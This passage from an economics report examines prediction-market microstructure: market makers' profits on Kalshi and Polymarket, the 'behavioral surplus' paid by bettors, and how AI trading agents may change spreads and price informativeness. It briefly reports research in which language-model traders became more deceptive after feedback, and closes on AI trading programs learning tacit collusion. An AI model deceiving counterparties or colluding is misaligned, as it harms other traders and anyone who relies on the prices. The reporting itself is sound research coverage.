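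If makers run the same language models as the snipers, the contest is again about speed, measured in seconds rather than microseconds. Budish and colleagues' condition then applies again, and the spread makers need depends on how many ordinary traders there are for each piece of news. Suppose a ruling will move a contract by 40 cents. A half-spread of 0.2 cents covers the maker's expected loss if 199 ordinary bettors trade before the ruling, but the maker needs 4 cents if only nine do.

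Sniping is therefore a bigger problem for small contracts, but the London data provide little evidence about them. A quarter of the 250 smaller companies that Aquilina and colleagues studied had almost no races. High-frequency firms went where there was enough trading to cover the cost of building an algorithm, whereas AI agents are probably strongest on small contracts.

A research advantage is even harder for makers to handle, because there may be no news event. The agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic used public information, but nothing on a maker's screen would have changed. The advantage could last for hours, until the agent's trades moved the price or someone else read the same results.

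Suppose that in the earlier example of the fund, besides the 90 investors and ten pieces of public news an hour, ten traders an hour arrive with research showing that the share is worth 10 cents more or less than the midpoint. The condition becomes 90s = 20(10 − s), and the half-spread rises from 1 cent to 1.8. If makers could always cancel in time after public news, the half-spread would fall back to 1 cent, but no lower. With 30 such traders an hour, it would be 2.5 cents even without any sniping.

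Something similar was already true in London, where only about 31% of the price movement against makers came from races. The other 69% came from ordinary trades, in which takers seem to have known something or guessed well. High-frequency trading gave makers a better defense against public news, but AI agents could increase the losses this defense does not cover.

Makers who can't keep up may also fare worse than slow makers did in London. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that snipers took there, but they could afford it because they lost so little in the average race. The small makers who supply most of the bids on Kalshi could lose several cents on a 50-cent contract to an agent with a better estimate. Makers with agents would also withdraw their mispriced offers sooner, leaving more of the informed takers to trade with makers who have no agents. Hendershott and colleagues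 warned in 2008 that algorithms could drive out other suppliers of liquidity in this way.

Stock markets also survived because ordinary investors kept trading, and this is the least reassuring part of the precedent. A London investor who bought £10,000 of shares in 2015 paid a half-spread of about £3, of which sniping accounted for some 50 pence. Pension funds and savers have good reasons to own shares and would not stop investing over 50 pence. Someone who pays 52 cents for the rate-cut contract when the midpoint is 50 is already paying a half-spread of 4%, or £400 on the same £10,000. If agents force market makers to double that half-spread, many bettors will notice, and most of them have no need to bet.

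## Who pays the market makers on prediction exchanges

Bettors on Kalshi pay the market makers by repeatedly accepting prices that lose them money, though they could easily stay away. Bartlett and O'Hara measured these payments across 41.6 million trades between July 2021 and March 11, 2026. They could calculate exactly what each trade earned a maker who held the contract to settlement, because Kalshi records which side was the taker and every contract settles at $0 or $1.

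The main comparison is between single-name and broad-based markets. Single-name markets concern one company or person, and a few insiders may already know the answer, such as whether Tesla will reach a delivery target. Broad-based markets concern inflation, interest rates, stock indexes or the price of Bitcoin, where nobody is likely to have decisive private information. The comparison excludes sports, politics and parlays, although they make up most of Kalshi's trading.

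### What a contract can cost a maker who keeps it

A stock dealer who sells to a well-informed buyer usually loses a few cents, because the price rises a little before the dealer buys the share back. Makers on prediction exchanges mostly don't buy back. Bartlett and O'Hara checked Polymarket's public records of what each account holds, using the data from Akey, Grégoire and colleagues' *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, and found that makers in markets that depended on a single event held 92% of their positions until settlement. Informed takers all want the same side, so a maker who has sold them "yes" finds few people willing to sell it back cheaply. The maker also rarely has a related asset to hedge with.

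Suppose the midpoint is 50 cents and a taker who knows that the event will happen buys "yes". The maker loses 50 cents less the half-spread, which Bartlett and O'Hara put at about 3 cents on average. If makers had no other income, a 3-cent half-spread would cover their losses if up to 6% of contracts went to such takers. If 20% did, the half-spread would have to be 10 cents, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

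Lopsided prices are more dangerous for market makers. A maker who buys "yes" at 90 cents from someone who knows the event won't happen loses 90 cents, but the half-spread at that price can't exceed 10 cents.

The 3-cent average is itself uncertain, because usable quotes exist for only about 7% of the trades.

### What makers earn, and from whom

Bartlett and O'Hara first checked whether informed trading was heavier in single-name markets. They measured how far takers' net buying moved the price in each five-minute interval, using the logarithm of the odds because a move from 5 cents to 6 means more than a move from 50 to 51. The same amount of net buying moved prices further in single-name markets, and the moves rarely reversed, which suggests they reflected information. Spreads were only about a cent wider in single-name markets, even when measured against the freshest quotes.

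Makers earned an average of 1.91 cents a contract in such markets, where standard theory implies they should do badly, compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based markets.

The difference comes from takers who buy "yes". In the typical single-name market, takers traded at "yes" prices 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such contracts paid out. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. In broad-based markets, the gap between price and payout rate was 0.2 points. Bartlett and O'Hara call the makers' gain from this overpayment the "behavioral surplus".

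Their profit figures also show where the money went. The table adds up the results for each side, before fees.

| | Single-name markets | Broad-based markets |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by takers who bought "yes" | $9.9 million | $43.8 million |
| Won by takers who bought "no" | $5.3 million | $11.6 million |
| Kept by makers | $4.6 million | $32.2 million |

In single-name markets, more than half of what "yes" buyers lost went to takers who bought "no". Some of those takers had inside information, but others may have just noticed that "yes" was overpriced. An agent doesn't need inside information to make that trade. This split also left makers with a thin margin. They would have earned nothing in single-name markets if "yes" buyers had lost 46% less and "no" buyers had won the same amount.

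Makers receive this income as many small wins and fewer large losses. In single-name markets they won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining an average of 16.34 cents, and lost an average of 23.13 cents on the rest. Bartlett and O'Hara split the profit into two parts:

- A maker who won exactly half the time at those stakes would lose 3.40 cents a contract, which is half the difference between the average loss and the average win.
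- Winning 63.4% of the time instead of 50% adds 5.31 cents, which brings the total to 1.91.

In broad-based markets, makers won 53.9% of the time. The two parts are −1.19 and +2.01 cents, for a total of 0.82.

A high win rate alone doesn't show that makers have an advantage. A maker who sells 20-cent contracts at a fair price wins on 80% of them but only breaks even. At the stakes above, makers needed to win 58.6% of the time to break even in single-name markets, and they beat that by about 5 percentage points. In broad-based markets they needed to win 52.3% of the time and beat that by less than 2 points.

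These profits are before fees. Kalshi charges takers a fee, and since April 2025 it has also charged makers in some markets between 0.02 and 0.44 cents a contract. The highest rate would take more than half of the 0.82 cents. The trade publication InGame estimated that takers paid Kalshi $263.5 million in fees in 2025, a little under 1.2% of volume. If that volume counts each contract as a dollar, as headline figures usually do, the exchange took about 1.2 cents a contract, more than makers earned in broad-based markets.

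The choice of measure can also make the same business look unprofitable. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and, as Bartlett and O'Hara report, found negative average percentage returns for makers as well as takers. Cheap contracts dominate an average of percentages, because a 5-cent contract that loses returns −100%, while a 95-cent contract that wins returns only about 5%. Bartlett and O'Hara instead measure cents per contract. Bürgi and colleagues' average is closer to what a small maker would earn by putting the same number of dollars into every contract.

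### Why nobody has competed the surplus away

If "yes" is overpriced, traders could sell it until the price is fair. Bartlett and O'Hara tested how a maker would have done by only selling "yes" in single-name markets. This maker would have earned $9.9 million, more than twice as much as makers who quoted both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from one market to the next, and every market in the worst fifth settled at "yes".

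Market makers who bid for "yes" as well as selling it lose money on those bids on average, but the bids work as insurance. When an event happens, a maker who sold "yes" to insiders also holds some that it bought cheaply from people who bet the wrong way. A maker who only sells lacks this protection and can't easily close the position, because other buyers rush in just when it wants to buy.

This obstacle may shrink. A seller can also reduce the risk by spreading money over thousands of unrelated markets, which an agent can follow cheaply. The seller would still have to put up the full amount at risk in each one. If enough capital arrived, ordinary bettors would pay fairer prices, and makers would have less money to absorb losses to informed takers.

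### Bezos and Netflix

In the Bezos market, makers lost money early on because the fraternity bought "no". Enthusiasts then bought enough "yes" (58% of all contracts that takers bought) to give makers an average profit of 3.3 cents a contract.

Makers lost money on the Netflix market, by contrast. Kalshi listed a contract on whether anyone would say "Warner Bros" in the company's earnings interview on January 20, 2026. About three minutes in, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos mentioned the plan to buy "Warner Brothers", and the price of "yes" jumped to about 90 cents. But Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes, takers who understood this bought 210,000 contracts of "no" while others bought 71,000 of "yes", and the price of "yes" fell below 40 cents. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview. Small earlier profits reduced their loss over the market's life to $75,754.

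The difference was how many people bet on the wrong side. In the Netflix interview market, three-quarters of the takers' contracts were on "no", so too few takers bet on "yes" to cover the makers' losses.

The Netflix case is also the better guide to what AI agents could do, because the Netflix traders needed only to read the rules and listen to a public broadcast, while the Bezos traders needed to know somebody at a party. An agent can read the rules and listen to the broadcasts for every company that reports on the same afternoon. Kalshi had listed 2,635 markets on earnings-call phrases by March 2026. Market makers could run the same agent and withdraw their bids once Sarandos had said the wrong words.

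Market makers can sometimes tell when they are likely to lose money without knowing why. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks worth $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. At prices between 30 and 70 cents in single-name markets, makers earned $36 to $46 per block in the four less one-sided fifths of the sample and lost $12 per block in the most one-sided fifth. The measure didn't predict losses in broad-based markets, where one-sided buying usually meant that people were following the latest move in Bitcoin or stocks.

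### How many informed takers a market can carry

Bartlett and O'Hara summarize the makers' position in one condition. Makers will keep quoting only if

s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

where s is the half-spread, α is the informed share of trading, σ is the behavioral surplus on each uninformed contract, and ℓ is the loss on each informed contract. Income is on the left and losses to informed takers are on the right.

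As an illustration, if s is 3 cents, ℓ is 50 cents, and 20% of takers are informed, makers lose 10 cents to informed takers per contract, averaged over all contracts. The spread covers 3 cents of that, so the other 80% of takers must supply the remaining 7, which requires σ to be at least 7/0.8 = 8.75 cents. If σ is half that, makers can tolerate an informed share of only about 13.6%. If σ is zero, the limit is 6%, as before.

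The 50-cent loss applies when makers trade against takers who know the answer. Agents that forecast from public sources are usually less certain, and makers' loss to them, ℓ, is only the agents' advantage over the price. The next table shows the highest informed share that makers can tolerate with a 3-cent half-spread.

| Behavioral surplus (σ) | Takers know the outcome (ℓ = 50) | Takers have a 20-cent advantage | Takers have a 10-cent advantage |
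|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75 cents | 20% | 41% | 63% |
| 4.4 cents | 14% | 30% | 51% |
| None | 6% | 15% | 30% |

Agents could make up half of all takers without driving makers out if their advantage were about 10 cents and uninformed takers still overpaid by at least 4.4 cents. A market that also attracts insiders can support fewer agents, because both groups profit from what uninformed takers overpay.

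AI could change every term in the condition. Forecasting agents raise α but lower the average ℓ because their advantages are smaller. If makers use agents to cut their costs, competition may narrow s, which leaves less to cover losses.

The effect on σ is the hardest to predict. Chatbots may talk some bettors out of overpaying, but the people most likely to ask for advice are probably the careful ones. Suppose 16 of every 100 takers know the outcome, 42 overpay by 12 cents, and 42 overpay by 5.5 cents. Then σ, the average overpayment among uninformed takers, is 8.75 cents, and makers earn about 2.4 cents a contract. If chatbots persuade the second group to leave, σ rises to 12 cents, but the informed share also rises, to 28%, and makers lose about 2 cents a contract.

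Bartlett and O'Hara did not estimate α and σ separately, so their actual values are unknown. With a 3-cent half-spread and a 50-cent loss per informed contract, their 1.91-cent profit figure would fit two markets equally well: one with 10% informed takers and a σ of 4.3 cents, and one with 20% informed takers and a σ of 11.1 cents. These markets would react very differently to the arrival of agents.

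### Whether the overpayment is shrinking

Bartlett and O'Hara's monthly figures up to March 2026 show no sign that bettors learned or that smarter traders corrected the prices. Trading in single-name markets grew from 0.3 million contracts a month in late 2023 to more than 80 million, while makers' profit stayed between about one and three cents a contract.

They also conclude that takers' errors grew. Makers' gain from winning more than half the time rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 8 cents a contract by early 2026. But the amount they lost because their losses were larger than their wins also grew, to about 6 cents a contract. A shift towards long shots could produce both changes without any increase in overpayment, since the seller of a long shot wins often but loses heavily when it loses, even at a fair price. Makers' steady net profit is safer evidence, and it suggests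 that overpayment has at least kept pace with any growth in informed trading.

The evidence since March is only indirect. Davis-Diver reports in The American Prospect that Flutter, which owns the betting company FanDuel, made $6 million from market making on prediction exchanges in the second quarter of 2026 and expected $50 million for the year. Its rival DraftKings also reported a profit from making markets on three exchanges, and the trading firm Jump doubled its prediction-market team in July. Firms would be unlikely to expand like this if the surplus had vanished. New makers could still shrink it, because each has to offer slightly better prices to win business.

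For the question of AI agents, it matters more that the data end in March, just before Metaculus' bots came close to matching its professional forecasters in spring 2026. Makers' profits up to then show that they could survive trading against insiders and human researchers, but are little evidence of how they would do in a market full of capable agents.

### Winners and losers on both exchanges

The same pattern appears on Polymarket. Akey and colleagues studied 588 million trades there, worth $67 billion, and found that the most successful 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted other people's offers. Winners in one month were only modestly more likely to win in the next, and even that may come from how the sample was selected, so some of the profits may be luck. About 40% of users came out ahead,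 three members of the team said in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026).

In betting on the November 2026 midterm elections, the top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million, and more than half of accounts lost money, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), a smaller study, avoids the problem of fees. It examines about a day of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes. Takers paid a 1.8% fee, while makers paid no fee and received no rebate. After fees, makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. Makers who traded persistently earned more than 91% of their profit at settlement and the rest from buying and selling beforehand.

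Takers' mistakes there depended on how Bitcoin's price was moving. When it moved steadily in one direction, the side priced near 29 cents won about 7% of the time, so its buyers overpaid heavily. When it kept reversing, that side won about 37% of the time, so its buyers underpaid. Makers therefore cannot count on a fixed σ, even in contracts that are correctly priced on average.

Takers on Kalshi lost an estimated $583.5 million from the exchange's launch to May 15, 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). That is about 1.8% of the more than $32 billion they traded. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, and complex contracts, mostly parlays, for over $100 million. Single-name markets, the best-studied part of the surplus, account for little of the money.

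The think tank treats every taker as an ordinary user. But some takers are professionals or insiders whose winnings reduce the total loss, so ordinary takers probably lost more than $583.5 million. However, some ordinary users also post offers and share in the makers' gains.

Kalshi rejects the comparison with a casino. Its spokeswoman, Elisabeth Diana, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that a casino can set prices alone, whereas market makers compete with thousands of others. Bartlett and O'Hara's account supports her description of the competition, but it also shows that makers can profit without being able to set prices alone, as long as takers predictably overpay.

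Makers do not always profit. In a study of Kalshi data that Davis-Diver cites, takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers gained as much, but the reverse was true in the exchange's early days, before institutions such as Susquehanna began making markets. Small makers without good forecasts could lose to takers again if takers' agents improve faster than theirs.

Some markets may already be hostile to market makers. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, looked at 400,000 settled Polymarket markets and found that 52% of long-shot bets on military and defense questions won. Fairly priced long shots would lose most of the time. The finding doesn't measure the makers' overall results, so enthusiasts may still have covered the makers' losses there, as they did in the Bezos market.

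### Will losing bettors stay?

Market makers need a steady supply of losing bettors. In September, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported a survey in which nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users said they had lost money, so many of them evidently know that they lose. According to the Roosevelt Institute, Kalshi has acknowledged having nearly three losing users for every winner.

Traditional gambling offers some evidence that people who lose money will keep betting. FlowingData (2026), summarizing a Washington Post analysis, reports that Polymarket users lose at roughly the same rate as online gamblers, who have kept bookmakers in business for years. The Roosevelt Institute cites a study in which the median user lost 8% of the money bet on prediction markets, compared with 5% at sportsbooks. An analyst quoted by Davis-Diver found that the worst-performing quarter of Kalshi users lost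 28 cents per dollar, compared with 11 cents at other gambling sites. If the last two comparisons are right, prediction exchanges may lose customers faster than bookmakers do.

Interest also depends on the subject. Bettors traded $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections and less than a third as much on those of 2026, but Radde notes that they had already traded about $3 billion on those of 2028. Presidential candidates and football teams attract people who care about the result, while few people care that way about the inflation rate.

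### Thin trading in financial contracts

Economic contracts are among the most useful to outsiders, but they generate very little behavioral surplus. Of the 4 billion contracts in Bartlett and O'Hara's broad-based group, less than 3% were on inflation, employment or economic growth, while 64% were on cryptocurrencies.

Much of this trading is spread over markets too small to fund much research. Among the broad-based markets for which Bartlett and O'Hara had quotes, the median market traded 1,263 contracts. At 0.82 cents per contract, all its makers together would earn about $10. The median among the much larger number of markets without quotes was 310 contracts, which would earn the makers about $2.50. The AI forecast that FutureSearch ran for Alexander cost $8. A maker who paid that for a single forecast would spend most of what all the makers earn in the first market, and more than they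 all earn in the second.

Makers as a group made money in only 49.4% of broad-based markets, and their median result was a loss of one cent. Their profits come from the markets that were large or where they got lucky. A firm that quotes thousands of markets can rely on the average, but a person who quotes a handful depends mostly on luck.

Political markets are often thin too. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found that 87% of the 7,466 markets on US congressional races held less than $10,000 in August 2026. Dai and colleagues (2026), cited in *Who Aggregates Information?*, found that even in the busy five-minute Bitcoin contracts, market makers sharply cut the quantities they offer when the result is still in doubt near the end.

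In the condition above, σ is close to zero for a typical economic contract, so the spread must cover nearly all of the market maker's losses to informed traders. If the informed takers were agents with a 10-cent advantage, a 3-cent half-spread would cover those losses up to an informed share of 30%. On such a lightly traded contract, two or three of these agents could easily exceed that share.

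## Whether prices still gather information when machines trade

Even if the market makers on an inflation contract could stay in business, the contract's price could still be useless to a newspaper. A useful price has to combine what different traders know. One trader may have studied wage data while another has talked to shopkeepers about their next price rise. Neither sees the other's work, so each has to infer what the other has found from movements in the price.

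### Three traders who each know part of the answer

Galanis tested whether AI agents can make these inferences. In each market, three agents trade a contract on whether a company's profit will exceed 1 million. The outcome depends on sales in three countries, and sales in each are equally likely to be strong or weak. The agents know the rules and take turns trading. A formula takes the other side of every trade, so no agent has to wait for a counterparty.

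In the easy setting, each trader knows the sales in one country, and the contract pays $1 if sales are strong in at least two. Suppose they are strong in all three. The first trader sees strong sales in its own country, so it puts the chance that at least one other country is strong at 75% and buys until the price is 75 cents. The second trader reasons that the first would have moved the price to 25 cents if its country had been weak, so that country must be strong. The second trader's own country is also strong, so it knows the contract will pay and buys until the price is $1.

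In the medium and hard settings, the contract pays a dollar only if sales are strong in all three countries. The first trader sets the price at 25 cents and the second raises it to 50. In the medium setting, the third country is weak, so the third trader knows that the contract will pay nothing and cuts the price to zero. In the hard setting, the third country is strong, and the third trader has to infer from both earlier prices that the other two are strong as well. Either of the first two traders would have cut the price to zero if its country had been weak, so the contract is worth a dollar.

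In the very hard setting, each trader knows the sales in the other two countries but not in its own, and the contract pays only if sales are strong in exactly two countries. Sales are strong in all three, so it will pay nothing. The first trader sees two strong countries and sets the price at 50 cents. The second also sees two and leaves the price unchanged.

The third trader can learn the answer from that lack of movement. The first trader would have set the price at zero if countries two and three had both been weak, so at least one of them is strong. If country three had been weak, the second trader would have concluded that country two was strong. It already knew about country one, so it would have known the answer and moved the price to zero or a dollar. It didn't move the price, so country three is strong too. The third trader then knows that all three are strong and cuts the price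 to zero.

Galanis adapted this setting from a well-known puzzle about three girls in red hats. Each girl sees only the others' hats and works out the color of her own when the others don't name theirs. In theory, all four settings should end at the right price, because Ostrovsky (2012) proved that fully rational traders always reach it with contracts of this kind, even if they try to hide what they know.

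### How language models did

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight language models, ranging from small ones that run on a personal computer to Gemini 3 Flash. In April, he added 576 markets with three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market ends near the truth if its final price is within 10 cents of what the contract paid.

| Setting | Correct price after each trader (cents) | Median price of the winning side, January (cents) | Ended near the truth, four strongest January teams | Ended near the truth, April |
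|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75, 100, 100 | Almost 100 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 25, 50, 0 | Almost 100 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 25, 50, 100 | 73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 50, 50, 0 | 50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium setting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the third trader always moves last and already knows the answer from its own country, so it doesn't have to learn anything from the price. The easy and hard settings do require this, and there the stronger models improved but still often failed.

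In the very hard setting, two-thirds of the April markets ended within 10 cents of 50, the price each trader would set if it ignored the other two. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer, compared with 10.4% in April. The stronger April models made fewer confident mistakes but reached the right answer no more often. A newspaper relying on these prices would be misled less often, but it could not tell whether a price of 50 cents meant that the evidence was balanced or that the traders had failed to combine it.

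More trading rounds did not help, and neither did telling the agents to plan ahead or letting them post public comments, although three honest comments would have settled every market. The agents tended to hold back, writing an average of 83.5 words in their private notes and 40 in public. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what had and hadn't worked in the first round. Accuracy did not improve, and the agents became more deceptive.

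Because of these failures, the average agent lost £46 of its £1,000, whereas correct reasoning would have earned it £25. The difference went to the formula on the other side of the trades. Poor reasoning by traders can therefore benefit whoever provides the liquidity, even as it harms people who rely on the price.

### People find this hard too

The agents' limit seems close to the human one, though no people traded in these markets, so the comparison relies on other experiments. Kneeland (2015), which Galanis cites, estimated that 93% of people act rationally, but only 44% do so when success requires three layers of reasoning about other people's reasoning, and 22% when it requires four. In Weber's (2001) version of the hats puzzle, people also did worse as the number of steps increased.

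Even without AI agents, markets gather some kinds of information better than others. Page and Siemroth (2021) studied 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

Other experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested models in a classic type of auction where human buyers and sellers reliably reach an efficient outcome, and the models did not match them. But Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models kept the price close to the asset's real value in a laboratory market where human traders reliably create bubbles.

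Galanis' results may already be out of date. The strongest models tested date from April 2026, and labs have since released better ones. The January models could describe the hats puzzle fairly accurately when asked, but none recognized that they were playing it. A newer model, or one with a better prompt, might. But real markets are harder because agents don't know who holds which facts, and many trades come from people who know nothing, so a move to 75 cents may not reflect any information.

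### A small minority makes prices accurate

Prices on real prediction markets do gather information. One day before companies reported their earnings, Polymarket prices correctly indicated whether the company would beat analysts' forecasts 78% of the time, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

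In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Gomez-Cram and colleagues attribute this kind of accuracy to about 3% of accounts. They examined Polymarket trading from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion. They compared each account's actual profit with what the same trades would have earned if the trader had picked sides at random. The 3.14% of accounts that passed this test produced most of the price discovery, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The other accounts produced most of the volume without making prices more accurate.

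Some of the 3% were probably lucky. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that only 44% of the accounts classed as skilled still qualified when the researchers checked them on other data. That is far more than the roughly 3% expected if the label meant nothing, so a core of traders does seem to be skilled.

The test also misses some well-informed traders. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) notes that it excludes accounts that traded on fewer than ten events. Three accounts that made more than $630,000 betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, therefore count as "lucky winners". One of them probably belonged to a US soldier whom prosecutors have charged with trading on classified information.

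The researchers looked for such people separately and flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before one event and went quiet after it. Per dollar, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as the skilled traders did, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*. But they traded on too few events to explain the exchange's overall accuracy.

The 3% is a share of accounts, so it does not give the informed share of trading (α) that determines whether market makers can survive. It suggests that prices depend on a small group of traders whom agents could replace without most users noticing. Whether prices would improve depends on what the agents know that those traders didn't, and on what those traders knew that the agents can't find out.

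### Does cheap information drive out research?

Fast trading programs seem to have made some research less worthwhile. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used 54,879 company-quarters of US stock trading to estimate how much of the news in an earnings report was already in the share price before the report came out. Prices contained 9% to 13% less of that news for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic trading. The effect appeared as early as a month before the report.

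Suppose a report will raise a share's value by $2, and investors' research would normally move the price by $1 before its release. With one standard deviation more algorithmic trading, the price might move by only 90 cents. This is probably because investors who do research buy gradually, and the algorithms detect the buying and push the price up before they have finished. Research then earns them less, so they do less of it.

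The same machines that make prices accurate within milliseconds may make them less accurate weeks ahead, and the longer horizon matters more to a lender. But the algorithms Weller studied mostly did no research, whereas AI agents do, and their research might make up for the research they discourage others from doing.

Dugast and Foucault (2018), in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, modeled machines that supply information quickly but imperfectly. In an example based on their model, a share is worth either $49 or $51, with equal probability. An agent's quick reading of a company report suggests $51. The reading has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being meaningless, in which case the share is still worth $50 on average. An analyst needs a week to find out which.

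If nobody trades on the quick reading, the price is still $50 when the analyst finishes. The analyst makes $1 a share if the reading was right and nothing if it was meaningless, or 80 cents on average. If agents do trade on it, the price rises to $50.80 before the analyst finishes. The analyst then makes only 20 cents by buying if the reading was right, and 80 cents by selling if it was meaningless, or 32 cents on average. If that doesn't cover the cost of a week's work, the analyst stops doing the research, and the price stays at $50.80 instead of moving to $51 or back to $50.

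Unreliable readings have the opposite effect. If the quick reading is right only 20% of the time, agents who trade on it raise the analyst's average profit from 20 cents to 32, because they leave more mistakes to correct. An earlier draft, *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017), puts the dividing line between the two effects somewhere below 50% once the number of traders and the price of research have adjusted. The draft also mentions a real bad signal from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost 1.45% immediately and recovered in less than three minutes.

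As AI agents get better at quick readings, they should take more of the analysts' income. But in the model, only quick readings get cheaper. AI agents also lower the cost of the week of analysis, and an analysis that costs a few dollars can be worth doing for a much smaller profit.

In a later model, *Equilibrium data mining and data abundance*, Dugast and Foucault (2025) found that more data always makes prices more informative. Quantitative fund managers in the model search for patterns that predict returns and compete with human experts, and more data improves the best patterns available. Managers can still earn less on average, because more informative prices leave them less to gain. Together, the two models suggest that cheap information makes prices less informative mainly when it makes mediocre information available early and better information unprofitable.

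### What agents can read, and what someone has to see

The profits from analyzing public sources are already shrinking. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that GPT-4 could predict share returns from company news, but that these predictions became less useful as more investors adopted language models. One would expect this if prices now absorb the news faster.

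Reading the news sooner is not always worth much to society, however. Chen and colleagues cite Hirshleifer's (1971) argument that a trader can profit from learning early what everyone will soon learn anyway, without helping anyone else much. Discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden is more valuable. Much of this hidden information comes from people on the spot, such as a soldier, a shop manager or an investor who visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong.

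Shimao uses the supplier example to show how better AI can reduce the effect of such knowledge on prices. Suppose the visit suggests that orders are 1,000 units above the public forecast. The investor knows this impression could be wrong, and so raises the forecast by half of that, or 500. Now suppose an AI system first reads everything public and removes half the uncertainty about orders. If the visit again suggests 1,000 units more than forecast, the investor should rely on it less and raise the forecast by only about 333. The investor is also more confident, and so trades more on any given forecast, but Shimao shows that under certain conditions this only partly makes up for the smaller revision.

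In Shimao's numerical example, prices reveal private news about 16% less clearly once some investors have adopted advanced AI and everyone has retrained their systems on the new prices. As advanced AI spreads, observers who lack the tools to do the public analysis themselves get about 36% more information from the price, while the price adds about 13% less information for those with advanced tools.

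Evidence from outside the model is consistent with this but modest. Across 58,807 company-quarters, adding current market data such as the share price reduced the error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60% and that of a more sophisticated one by 0.14%. In 50 test cases, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its earnings forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did when both received the same private estimate. Neither test shows that real prices now contain less private information.

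Private information reaches a price only if trading on it is profitable. Suppose a shop manager can tell from the stockroom that a contract on a company's sales, priced at 50 cents, is worth 70. With a half-spread of 2 cents, buying 500 contracts earns an average of $90. If agents have already pushed the price to 65 by analyzing public delivery records, the same purchase earns $15, and the manager may not bother. The price would then stay 5 cents too low, though still much more accurate than it was without the agents.

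This squeeze affects only private facts that leave public traces. The fraternity's news about Jeff Bezos left none, so agents would not have reduced its value as long as market makers kept quoting. If makers feared the agents and widened the half-spread to 20 cents, the fraternity's news would still have been worth trading on, but the shop manager's would not, even at the original 50-cent price. Liquidity therefore matters most for getting useful but inconclusive information into prices.

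Agents might also help people with local knowledge to trade. A manager who would not open an account and study the order book for $15 might let an agent do it. The law will still keep some information out of the market, as the soldier's case shows.

### Agents that copy the price

An agent that takes its estimate from the market price adds no information to it, but its forecasts can still be accurate. On the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction platforms, repeating the platform's own forecast scores about 81.5 out of 100. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the platform's forecast the most powerful single input for these questions. A developer who rewards an agent only for accuracy will therefore tend to get one that relies heavily on the price.

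People rely on prices too, and the resulting mistakes can last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly pushed the price up or down in 817 prediction markets, and the effect was still visible 60 days later. If a random burst of buying moves the rate-cut contract from 50 cents to 54, traders with their own estimates will sell it back down, but traders who copy the price will take 54 as the new estimate. A newspaper that compares the price with a chatbot's forecast may then find that both are 54% and wrongly treat the match as confirmation.

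Copying can also waste good research. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater, found that the best mix of its system's forecasts and prices on heavily traded markets gave the AI about a third of the weight. Suppose the market price is 50 cents, the contract can be bought for 52 cents, and an agent's own research points to 62%. An owner who gives the agent a third of the weight gets 54% and buys. If the agent sees the price first and lowers its estimate to 56%, the same calculation gives 52%, so the owner doesn't trade and the price never reflects the research.

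## What happens when many agents trade alike

Competition among informed traders pushes prices towards the truth, but AI agents that operate in the same markets every day may learn to trade less aggressively, as members of a cartel would. A crowd's mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated, and agents built on the same few models may make the same mistake within the same few minutes.

### Holding back without an agreement

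Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two trading programs into a market based on Kyle's model. In each round, both programs know what a new share is worth, place their orders at the same time and see the price afterwards. They cannot communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The earlier example of a share priced at $50 but worth $52 shows what the agents could gain by cooperating if every 100 shares traded again moves the price by 5 cents.

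| What the two traders do | Shares each buys | Average price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as one | 1,000 | $51.00 | $1,000 |
| Compete | 1,333 | $51.33 | $889 |
| One breaks ranks | 1,500 and 1,000 | $51.25 | $1,125 and $750 |

The temptation to break ranks leaves ordinary competitors in the second row.

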